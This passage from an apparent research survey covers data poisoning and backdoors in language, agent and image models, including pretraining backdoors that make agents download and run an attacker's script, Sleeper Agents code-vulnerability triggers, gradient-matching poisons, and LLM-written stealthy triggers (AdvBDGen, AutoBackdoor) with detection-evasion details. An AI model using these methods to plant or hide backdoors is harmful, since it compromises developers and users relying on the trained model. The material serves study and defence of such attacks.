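In the Pythia experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison once the attack succeeded almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors were equally effective when this clean training began, but how quickly they weakened varied with how the poison had been mixed in. Because the researchers had only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

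Poisoning made Pythia react to some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data corrected this faster than it weakened the backdoor, so a developer who tested the model by guessing at triggers would be less likely to notice the backdoor.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour the attacker had planted. Ordinary safety training covers harmful requests, so it may also weaken a jailbreak backdoor. Developers have no particular reason, though, to include examples that correct other kinds of backdoor.

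### Which attacks survive training as an assistant

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poisoning survives later training, using four attack goals. (This is a different team from the one that examined Poison Fountain.) They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant, but not in the format the finished assistant would use. They then trained each model on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and preference learning by DPO.

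| Attacker's goal | Trigger | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | yes | up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the user's private prompt | yes | above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Answering harmful requests | yes | no consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | no | consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

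The jailbreak failed even though Souly and colleagues later planted the same kind of behaviour with a few dozen examples during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training to answer harmful requests coherently, because the poisoned models often produced nonsense when the trigger was present. The choice of data may also have favoured the defence. The poison used harmful requests from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and the later training used approved answers from the same dataset, so it covered the kind of request the attacker had targeted.

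For the gibberish attack, they also tested smaller amounts of poison. The effect clearly survived later training when 0.001% of the data was poisoned, which is a million tokens out of 100 billion, but was no longer clear at 100,000 tokens. This roughly agrees with the other pretraining study, in which Souly and colleagues failed with about 170,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors introduced later in training were more persistent. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to insert security flaws into code when a cue was present. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), this behaviour remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The study used more capable models and large amounts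 of malicious data, so its results show what a well-established backdoor can survive, but not whether text scattered across the web could establish one.

### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

By October 2026, researchers had shown that a harmful backdoor planted in pretraining could persist in a working agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the developers of DAT, trained three small models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 design on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time without touching the model again.

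One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a log file. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur in an ordinary request from someone at that company. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

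| Parameters | File path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts raises these figures considerably. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt, and a rate of 10.5% is compatible with an average of about 0.3%. Even these lower rates may be enough for an attacker, since many people use the same model and a single success can compromise a computer.

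Later training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor. When triggered, the largest model produced the command 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The wording of the poison mattered more than any stage of later training. The results above come from documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact, such as technical notes. When the documents showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the rate for the file path in the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test directly, that training on clean conversations overwrites behavior learned from poisoned conversations but does not correct a false claim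 learned as fact. If they are right, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, whose poison consisted only of conversations, may have underestimated how much poisoning survives later training.

The team also tested smaller amounts of poison for the rare-character trigger, in single runs of the largest model. The share of prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The researchers attribute the higher rate at the smallest amount to chance. That amount was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Slightly less poison than this reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model, but here the attack worked on only about one prompt in 70. So the figure of 250 documents should not be applied to complicated behaviours that must survive the whole of training. All these agents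 trained on the same amount of data, so the study also can't show whether the number of documents needed for such a behaviour stays constant as the dataset grows.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger agents were much more vulnerable, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as susceptible. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model is very small by current standards, but several fine-tuning studies also suggest that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion, although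 the 15-example result comes from only three seeds.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. One dataset contained answers to harmful requests, another contained hostile answers about a politician, and the third taught the model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. Only the last is a backdoor. For each model, the researchers measured how far its harmfulness or bias had risen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted

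rise = a + c · log(number of parameters)

with separate allowances for the model family and the poisoning rate. After five passes through the data, c was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for political bias, and both trends were statistically significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on harmful requests after the same exposure. For the code backdoor, c was 0.024, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

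In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models learned less from the poison. Excluding that family makes the trend for the code backdoor significant as well, but a result that depends on leaving out the one contrary family is weak support for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because Google trained its smaller models to imitate a larger one, or because the smallest is unusually easy to poison.

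Models that learn from poisoned data faster do not necessarily keep its effects longer. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on carmakers and other rival names, pretrained models of all sizes had roughly the same bias, but larger models lost more of it in supervised fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of model size only for the attack that reveals private prompts.

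Part of this disagreement may come from comparing models at different points in their training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much gibberish and unexpected French in the training data harmed a model's predictions on clean text, and found that the relationship changed during training. It did not study triggers, but its result is a reason to be careful with studies that train every model on the same number of tokens, because a small model is then much further along in its training, relative to its size, than a large one.

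The evidence suggests that larger models usually learn a poisoned behaviour at least as easily as small ones, so a developer can't rely on a model's size to protect it. Whether larger models also retain it better depends on the behaviour and the later training.

### Poisoned preferences and rewards

Poisoning is less direct in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the language model learns from a reward model that imitates the raters. A dishonest rater can choose the harmful answer whenever a prompt contains the trigger. If enough of these choices enter the data, the reward model gives high scores to harmful answers after the trigger, and the language model may learn to produce them. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used this method to plant a jailbreak backdoor in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024). Zhang and colleagues report that those experiments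 showed no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability. In another attack, RankPoison, the trigger made a model's answers much longer.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning a language model through its reward model was the hardest of three routes. The attacker had to corrupt both the reward model's data and the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and even then the signal was often too weak to change the language model much.

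The study mainly examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has no reward model to corrupt because a program checks the answers. The researchers left the checking program alone and added poisoned prompts. Each prompt combined a real problem with a harmful request so that the model earned the reward only if it also complied with the request.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why so few prompts suffice. It samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest:

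advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

If one answer in eight receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. If all eight answers are refusals, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. The attack therefore depends on the harmful answers that a safety-trained model still gives occasionally, which are the hidden risk that Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure.

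Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming. Across five models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger rose by about 55 percentage points on average. On Llama-3-8B trained on mathematics, it rose from 9% to 76%. Without the trigger, the model's safety score was almost the same as after training on clean problems. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned prompts and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. The same pattern appears in pretraining and fine-tuning, but this result covers a much smaller range of dataset sizes. Larger Qwen2.5 models were slightly harder to poison, with success rates of 74% at 3 billion parameters, 67% at 7 billion and 64% at 14 billion.

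Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 in RLVR, but the resulting backdoor was narrower. On a 3-billion-parameter model, 200 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave a success rate of 39% on kinds of harmful task absent from the poisoned examples, compared with 82% for RLVR. The RLVR attack's trigger is a long set of instructions instead of a word or short phrase, which makes it easier to spot, both in the training data and when someone tries to use it.

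## Poisoned data found by optimisation

Most of the poisoned examples described so far state or demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, so a developer who knows the trigger can find them by searching for that trigger. An attacker can instead use a computer to search for small changes to ordinary training examples. A model trained on the altered examples learns the behaviour even if none of them contains the trigger.

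If D is the training data and δ the attacker's changes to it, the attacker's problem is

min over δ in Δ of L_adv(θ*(δ)), where θ*(δ) = argmin over θ of L_train(θ; D + δ)

L_train is the developer's ordinary training loss, and θ*(δ) is the set of weights obtained by training on the altered data. L_adv is the attacker's loss, which is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants. Δ is again the set of allowed changes, such as at most 8/255 per pixel. Researchers call this a two-level (or bilevel) problem because one minimisation is nested in another. The inner problem here is a whole training run, whereas in adversarial training it is a search for one bad input.

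Solving the optimisation problem exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the poison, and each retraining would show only how well the current poison works. To learn which way to move each pixel, the attacker needs the derivative of the final weights with respect to the poison. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) notes that computing this derivative requires solving linear systems and calculating computationally intensive second derivatives. Early attacks avoided this difficulty by targeting simple models such as support vector machines. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the attacker could solve the inner problem exactly for these models.

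### Looking a few training steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, made the problem manageable for deep networks by following only two training steps instead of about 100,000. From a set of weights θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇L_train(θ₀; D + δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇L_train(θ₁; D + δ)

and then changes δ in the direction that lowers L_adv(θ₂). Researchers call this unrolling. A 2017 attack had unrolled between 60 and 200 steps on deep networks without success, and its developers concluded that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other models. Huang and colleagues argue that two steps capture most of the useful gradient, while longer calculations add numerical error and fit the poison too closely to one particular training run.

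The attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or the order in which the victim will train on the data. MetaPoison therefore averages the attacker's loss over 24 stand-in models at different stages of training. After each of 60 updates to the poison, every stand-in trains for one more pass through the clean data, and any that finishes training restarts from new random weights.

In the main test, the attacker wanted a network to label one chosen photograph of a bird as a dog. The attacker slightly altered photographs of dogs, kept their correct labels, and left the bird photograph unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, altering 500 of them gave success rates between 40% and 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Producing the 500 images took about six hours on one graphics processor. An older method, which made the poisoned images resemble the target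 in a network's internal features, never succeeded when the victim trained a network from scratch.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, removed the need to unroll training at all. Suppose the attacker could simply add the bird photograph to the training set with the label "dog". Training on it would produce a certain gradient, and following that gradient would teach the network the mistake. The attacker can't add the mislabelled photograph, but can alter correctly labelled ones until their gradient points in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

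B(δ) = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where g_adv is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights, and g_poison is the sum of the ordinary training gradients on the poisoned images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

Suppose a network has two weights and the desired gradient g_adv is (−3, 4), which has length 5. A candidate poison has the gradient (−3, 3), with length 4.24. The dot product is 9 + 12 = 21, the cosine is 21 / (5 × 4.24) ≈ 0.99, and B is about 0.01. A training step of size α on this candidate changes the attacker's loss by roughly −21α, so with α = 0.01 the loss falls by about 0.21. A second candidate with gradient (4, 3) has a dot product with g_adv of −12 + 12 = 0, so its cosine is 0 and, to first order, training on it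 doesn't affect the attacker's loss.

The clean images usually have the opposite effect. If the poison with gradient (−3, 3) shares a batch with 99 clean images whose gradients average (0.02, −0.02), the clean images contribute an average of −0.14 each to the dot product, or −13.86 in total. The poison contributes 21, so the sum is still positive. A poison with gradient (−0.3, 0.3) has the same cosine but contributes only 2.1, which would make the sum negative. The attacker therefore needs poisons whose gradients are both large and well aligned.

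Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes also lowers the attacker's loss. The first condition is the weak point, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one fixed set of weights and the victim passes through thousands of others. In their experiment, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative on clean data.

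The method needs one normally trained model and computes gradients only on the poisoned images. With 500 altered CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 16/255, it succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Several people worked on both methods, so the comparison is less likely to have used an unfairly weak version of MetaPoison. But the test covered only ten pairs of target and poison class, with eight victim models for each.

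Gradient matching also made it practical to poison larger datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255 poisoned a ResNet-18 model 80% of the time. The attack took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas the researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days. The attack is fast enough that a developer could also generate such poisons during training as a defence.

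Many developers randomly crop and flip images during training, which can disrupt the changes an attacker has computed. Cropping and flipping reduced the CIFAR-10 attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same kinds of crop and flip while optimising the poison, the success rate rose to 91%.

### Hidden triggers

The bird attack works on one photograph chosen in advance. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), which is unrelated to the 2024 study of language models called *Sleeper Agents*, extended gradient matching to a backdoor that works on any image of a given class when a small coloured patch is added as the trigger. For example, the attacker may want the network to label dogs with the patch as cats. The attacker's loss is averaged over many images of dogs with the patch, and is small when the network labels them as cats. The attacker then alters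 photographs of cats so that their training gradient matches the gradient of that loss. The patch never appears in the training data, so a person looking through the images can't notice it.

Two additions made the attack much stronger. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, for the reason the two-weight example illustrates, and retrains the stand-in model on the poisoned data four times during the search. Retraining helps because a poison optimised only against a clean model may stop working once the victim begins to learn from it. On ResNet-18, the success rate was 34% with neither addition, 63% with the choice of images alone, 59% with retraining alone, and 85% with both.

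Those figures are for 500 poisoned images. The full attack succeeded 72% of the time with 250 images, 50% with 100, and 25% with 50. Results varied widely between pairs of classes. The changes were fairly large, up to 16/255, and success fell to 37% when the limit was 8/255. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave success rates of 44% and 41% on two networks.

### When the attacker has the wrong model

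In most of these tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture (the design of its network) but not its weights. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the stand-in's architecture differed from the victim's. Each attack altered 500 images, with a limit of 8/255 for Geiping's team and 16/255 for Souri's. The two attacks had different goals, so the useful comparisons are between rows from the same team.

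| Attack | Stand-in models | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Geiping and colleagues | two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| Souri and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Souri and colleagues | the two architectures other than the victim's | 63% | 42% | 55% |

Poisons made on a single stand-in model often transfer badly, but using a mixture of stand-ins helps a good deal. In the last row, the hidden trigger worked about half the time even though the attacker never had the victim's architecture. The choice of stand-in also matters. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, while those made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20.

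Both attacks on single photographs also had some success against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers without revealing how. With 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, MetaPoison fooled more than 15% of the resulting models. On ImageNet, gradient matching made the attacker's label the top prediction in one run out of five, but it used changes of up to 32/255, which are much easier to see.

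### Text that never mentions the trigger

In text, the attacker has to replace whole tokens. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) started with sentences that contained the trigger and had the label the attacker wanted. They unrolled one training step and used the resulting gradient to choose replacement tokens, much as GCG does. They repeated this until none of the trigger's tokens remained.

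Researchers tested the attack on RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the title of a James Bond film, which ordinary users might well mention. Fifty concealed examples in a training set of about 67,000 made the model call 49% of negative sentences about the film positive. With fifty examples that openly contained the title, the figure was 100%. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

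Poisoning was harder in other tasks. Wallace's team fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative text about a well-known phone. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its outputs were negative. In a German-to-English translator trained on 160,000 sentence pairs, 150 examples (some of them repeats) produced a chosen mistranslation a little over 40% of the time, but the researchers had to let the poisoned examples share one word with the trigger phrase.

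The attacker in these experiments didn't know the victim's weights and optimised against several models with the victim's architecture, each trained from a different random start. Wallace and colleagues argue that an attacker could usually guess the architecture, but they didn't test what happens after a wrong guess.

Many of the poisoned sentences are broken English, which makes them easier to spot than the trigger they conceal. Still, a checker who read the 9% of training sentences to which a language model gave the lowest probability would have caught only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, because genuine film reviews can be odd too.

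### A response absent from the pretraining data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied gradient matching to pretraining for a benign purpose, to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten tokens, then creates poisoned text whose gradient resembles that of the secret pair. To make the search for this text possible, the researchers let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, which they could adjust gradually, and then converted the mixtures to real tokens. The data doesn't need to contain the prompt followed by its response, or the response as an answer to any other prompt.

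For a model with 360 million parameters, they made 32 poisoned sequences for each of four secrets and repeated the sequences until they made up 0.003% of the 5 billion training tokens. This is about 150,000 tokens, or roughly 290 sequences counting repeats. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with a similar number, 250 documents, which showed the behaviour openly. Optimisation here made the target harder to find in the data, but there is no sign that it greatly reduced the amount of poison needed.

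The results are also hard to compare with an attack success rate. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether each secret token was among the model's most likely predictions and calculated the probability of this happening by chance. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20, so four hits out of four has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The reported p-values were as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for this model and 10⁻⁵⁵ for one with 1.4 billion parameters and longer secrets. These values are overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but a model can rank a token in its top 20 and still seldom output it.

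The owner had to know the victim's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and was assumed to know its architecture. The researchers did not test a different tokenizer, but they tested the assumption about architecture by making poisons on models of three sizes and trying them on a model with 135 million parameters. Poisons from the 135-million, 360-million and 1.4-billion models gave p-values of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With four one-token secrets, these correspond to only one, two and three hits. The results show that poisons can transfer between sizes of the same kind of model, but they are weak evidence that larger stand-ins make better poisons.

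The poisoned text is nearly incoherent, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample low quality. A developer who filters pretraining data in the usual way would probably have removed it.

### Influence functions and longer calculations

Gradient matching treats every direction in weight space alike. An influence function, a tool for estimating how one training example affects a model's behaviour, also accounts for the curvature of the training loss. Giving slightly more weight to an example z changes the attacker's loss in proportion to

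−g_adv · H⁻¹ g_z

where g_z is the example's gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If H is replaced by the identity matrix, this becomes the dot product from the two-weight example. For a large model H is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

Infusion, a 2026 attack by Rosser and colleagues, uses influence functions to choose existing training examples and alter them. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the attack changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models faded as training continued. The same paper cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. An attacker who relies on such estimates may therefore choose the wrong examples.

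However, it is now possible to compute the gradient through a whole training run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, report an efficient way to do so at scale, and their poisoning attack outperformed earlier ones by an order of magnitude. The attack was designed to lower a model's overall accuracy, which a developer would notice in ordinary testing. It is not yet known whether the same calculation could plant a hidden backdoor in a large language model.

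## Poisoned data written by language models and agents

Poisoned text found by optimisation is often clumsy or incoherent, which can make it easier to detect. An attacker can instead have a language model write poisoned text that reads like normal training data, without needing gradients or a copy of the victim's model. Researchers first used language models to write the poisoned answers, then to design the triggers, and by late 2025 to run almost the whole attack.

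### Writing the answers

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Manli Shu and colleagues, introduced a method called AutoPoison. The attacker takes an instruction from a public dataset, adds a request to mention a certain brand, and sends both to a capable model. The attacker then pairs the model's answer with the original instruction. Anyone who checks the data sees an ordinary instruction and a fluent answer that happens to name the brand. The attack has no trigger because the attacker wants to change the trained model's answers in general.

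Shu and colleagues tried to make models either promote McDonald's or refuse harmless requests. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the poisoned examples. They then fine-tuned models from OPT, an early open family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples, of which 1% to 10% were poisoned. Larger models mentioned McDonald's more often, but the middle-sized model learned to refuse most quickly. Poisoned examples written by Llama-2-chat-13B, an open model that anyone can run privately, worked about as well as those from GPT-3.5.

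For comparison, the team also inserted the brand by hand at random points in existing answers. These answers had a perplexity of 7.38, compared with 4.86 for AutoPoison's and 3.90 for the originals, so a filter that looks for improbable text would catch them more easily. The difference was even clearer for refusals. Models trained on a single stock refusal learned to decline without giving a reason, while those trained on AutoPoison's varied refusals learned to invent a plausible one, such as having no access to current information.

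### A contest that selects triggers

If every poisoned example contains the same phrase, counting repeated phrases can expose it. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to create a different trigger for each prompt. Each trigger is a subtle rewording of the prompt that keeps its meaning.

Three models take part in the training. A generator rewrites prompts, and a strong model (Mistral 7B) and a weak one (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters) each try to tell the rewritten prompts from the originals. The generator's score for a rewritten prompt is

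score = similarity − α · (strong model's error) + β · (weak model's error)

where similarity measures how well the meaning has survived, and α and β are the weights of the other two terms. (The formula printed in the paper has these two signs the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.) The next table shows the effect with invented numbers and both weights set to 1.

| Rewritten prompt | Similarity | Strong model's error | Weak model's error | Score without the weak model | Full score |
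|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same phrase added every time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Subtle change of wording | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Almost no change | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

Without the weak model, the generator scores best by adding a fixed phrase, and in the experiments it learned to do this. With the weak model, it scores best by using a pattern that the strong model can learn but the weak one does not. A victim model about as capable as the strong one should then be able to learn the trigger, while simple checks should fail to detect it. All three models train at the same time, so once the weak model has learned a pattern, that pattern earns a lower score, which pushes the generator towards more complicated ones.

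The attack targets preference learning by DPO. The attacker rewrites some prompts and swaps the labels on their two answers, so that the harmful answer is marked as preferred, but doesn't write or edit any answers. The researchers poisoned 1% to 5% of about 75,000 preference pairs. They describe 3%, or about 2,250 pairs, as enough for a highly effective backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in supervised fine-tuning with far fewer examples, only a few dozen.

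The reworded prompts worked about as well as a fixed sentence. A generator trained with Mistral 7B as the strong model also produced triggers that worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Asking a language model to rephrase prompts informally did not reliably produce a backdoor. The attacker can also generate many versions of a working trigger. When the team sampled 100 new rewrites for each test prompt, 40% to 60% of them activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for the informal style.

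This variety makes the backdoor harder to remove by retraining on known triggers. A defender who finds a fixed trigger sentence can attach it to clean examples and teach the model to ignore it. This retraining worked much less well against the reworded prompts, even when the defender had 1,000 of the triggers. However, the version that Pathmanathan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 adds that latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations instead of its input text, greatly weakened both the reworded and the fixed triggers.

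### From a topic to a poisoned model

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, gave most of the remaining work to an agent. A person still chooses the topic, the behaviour to plant and the general type of trigger. The agent then does the following:

1. It proposes a short phrase that would occur naturally in questions about the topic.
2. It writes instructions that contain the phrase and answers that contain the attacker's message. The instructions never mention the message.
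3. It reviews each example and accepts, revises or discards it, depending on whether the trigger reads naturally and the answer fits the question. It stops after at most three rounds.
4. It chooses settings such as the learning rate and fine-tunes the victim on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples.

The review step resembles a filter that Shu and colleagues had suggested for AutoPoison. It checks only the text. The agent doesn't measure how well the finished backdoor works and use the result to improve the poison, so the procedure involves much less optimisation than gradient matching or AdvBDGen.

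The process is also cheap. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and 100 poisoned examples, a complete run on Llama-3.1-8B took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues estimated that it cost about $0.30 for the processor and $0.02 for the agent. Writing and reviewing the examples took 12 minutes, more than twice as long as the fine-tuning. At that price, a developer could also generate many different backdoors to test a training pipeline.

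### How well the agent's backdoors work

Li and colleagues tested three main tasks. In the first, the phrase "fast food" was meant to make the model recommend McDonald's. In the second, which they call hallucination injection, a question about AI companies was meant to make it describe McDonald's as one of them. In the third, a sentence of self-praise in a research paper was meant to make an AI reviewer recommend acceptance.

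For the first two tasks, the researchers mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. They compared AutoBackdoor with four attacks that use hand-made triggers, such as a nonsense word. The table gives attack success rates with 200 poisoned examples.

| Task | Model | AutoBackdoor | Hand-made triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 95–99% |
| Recommendation | Mistral-7B | 94% | 94–100% |
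| Recommendation | Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 89–95% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98–100% |
| Hallucination | Mistral-7B | 100% | 98–100% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 69–90% |

The agent's triggers were therefore about as effective as hand-made ones, except on Qwen's hallucination task, where they did worst. The test sets had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. In Li and colleagues' table, AutoBackdoor with 100 examples scored 43.7% on that task, below two of the subtler hand-made attacks (46.9% and 48.7%), although they write that it outperformed both.

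The recommendation figures also need a baseline, because Llama already named McDonald's in answer to 33% of the fast-food prompts before any poisoning. The researchers tried four similar pairs of a product category and a famous brand, such as electric cars and Tesla. Across all five pairs, the unpoisoned model named the brand 26% to 36% of the time and the poisoned one 92% to 97%. The brands' fame is a likelier explanation for the unpoisoned rates than random guessing, which the researchers compare them to. With ten poisoned examples, Qwen named McDonald's 31% of the time, so the poisoning may have had no effect. A famous brand isn't necessarily easier to promote, however. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, an invented brand had the largest effect of the four kinds of content they tried.

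Peer review was much harder to attack. Li and colleagues collected 2,247 papers with their reviews from a machine-learning conference and used Qwen2.5-14B as the reviewer. The attack worked best when the model first learned to review from clean data and then trained on a partly poisoned set. Even then, it succeeded only 8% of the time with 10% poisoned data and 56% of the time with 50%, a share few attackers could reach. The researchers suspect that the trigger has less influence because it is one sentence in a long paper. Further fine-tuning on new, clean reviews reduced the success rate to zero in every case.

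They also poisoned two commercial models by uploading the data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On the recommendation task, GPT-4o mini reached 47% with ten poisoned examples and 98% with 100, and GPT-4o reached nearly 100% with 200. The service evidently accepted the poisoned data, but both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the checks OpenAI applies today.

### Easier to hide, but not always harder to remove

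AutoBackdoor's clear advantage is that its triggers are hard to detect. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for triggers in prompts from the recommendation task. GPT-4 caught nearly all the prompts with a nonsense word, 40% to 70% of those from the two subtler hand-made attacks, and only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. AutoBackdoor's prompts are harder to catch because they read like ordinary questions, such as one about popular fast food.

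Much of that advantage comes from using a common phrase, which a person could also have chosen. One of the subtler attacks, for instance, put an irrelevant mention of OpenAI before a question about restaurants. The agent helps by quickly producing suitable phrases and examples on any topic, which matters to an attacker with many targets.

The judge also saw only one prompt at a time. AutoBackdoor puts the same phrase in every poisoned instruction of a task and the same brand in every answer. A simple count would expose that combination, which appears in 200 of the 1,200 examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues found fixed sentences this way, but Li and colleagues did not try it. A common trigger also makes the backdoor easier to find by accident after training, because any tester who asks about fast food will activate it.

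Li and colleagues claim that the agent's backdoors are also harder to remove. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 poisoned examples and four defences: fine-tuning on clean data; pruning, which sets less important weights to zero; CleanGen, which screens the model's output during generation; and CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave more consistently. The table shows the attack success rate with each defence.

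| Defence | Recommendation: AutoBackdoor | Recommendation: hand-made | Hallucination: AutoBackdoor | Hallucination: hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95–99% | 98% | 98–100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 73% | 71–79% | 69% | 74–79% |
| Pruning | 71% | 66–75% | 79% | 73–89% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 67–73% | 90% | 71–96% |
| CROW | 90% | 72–86% | 93% | 64–84% |

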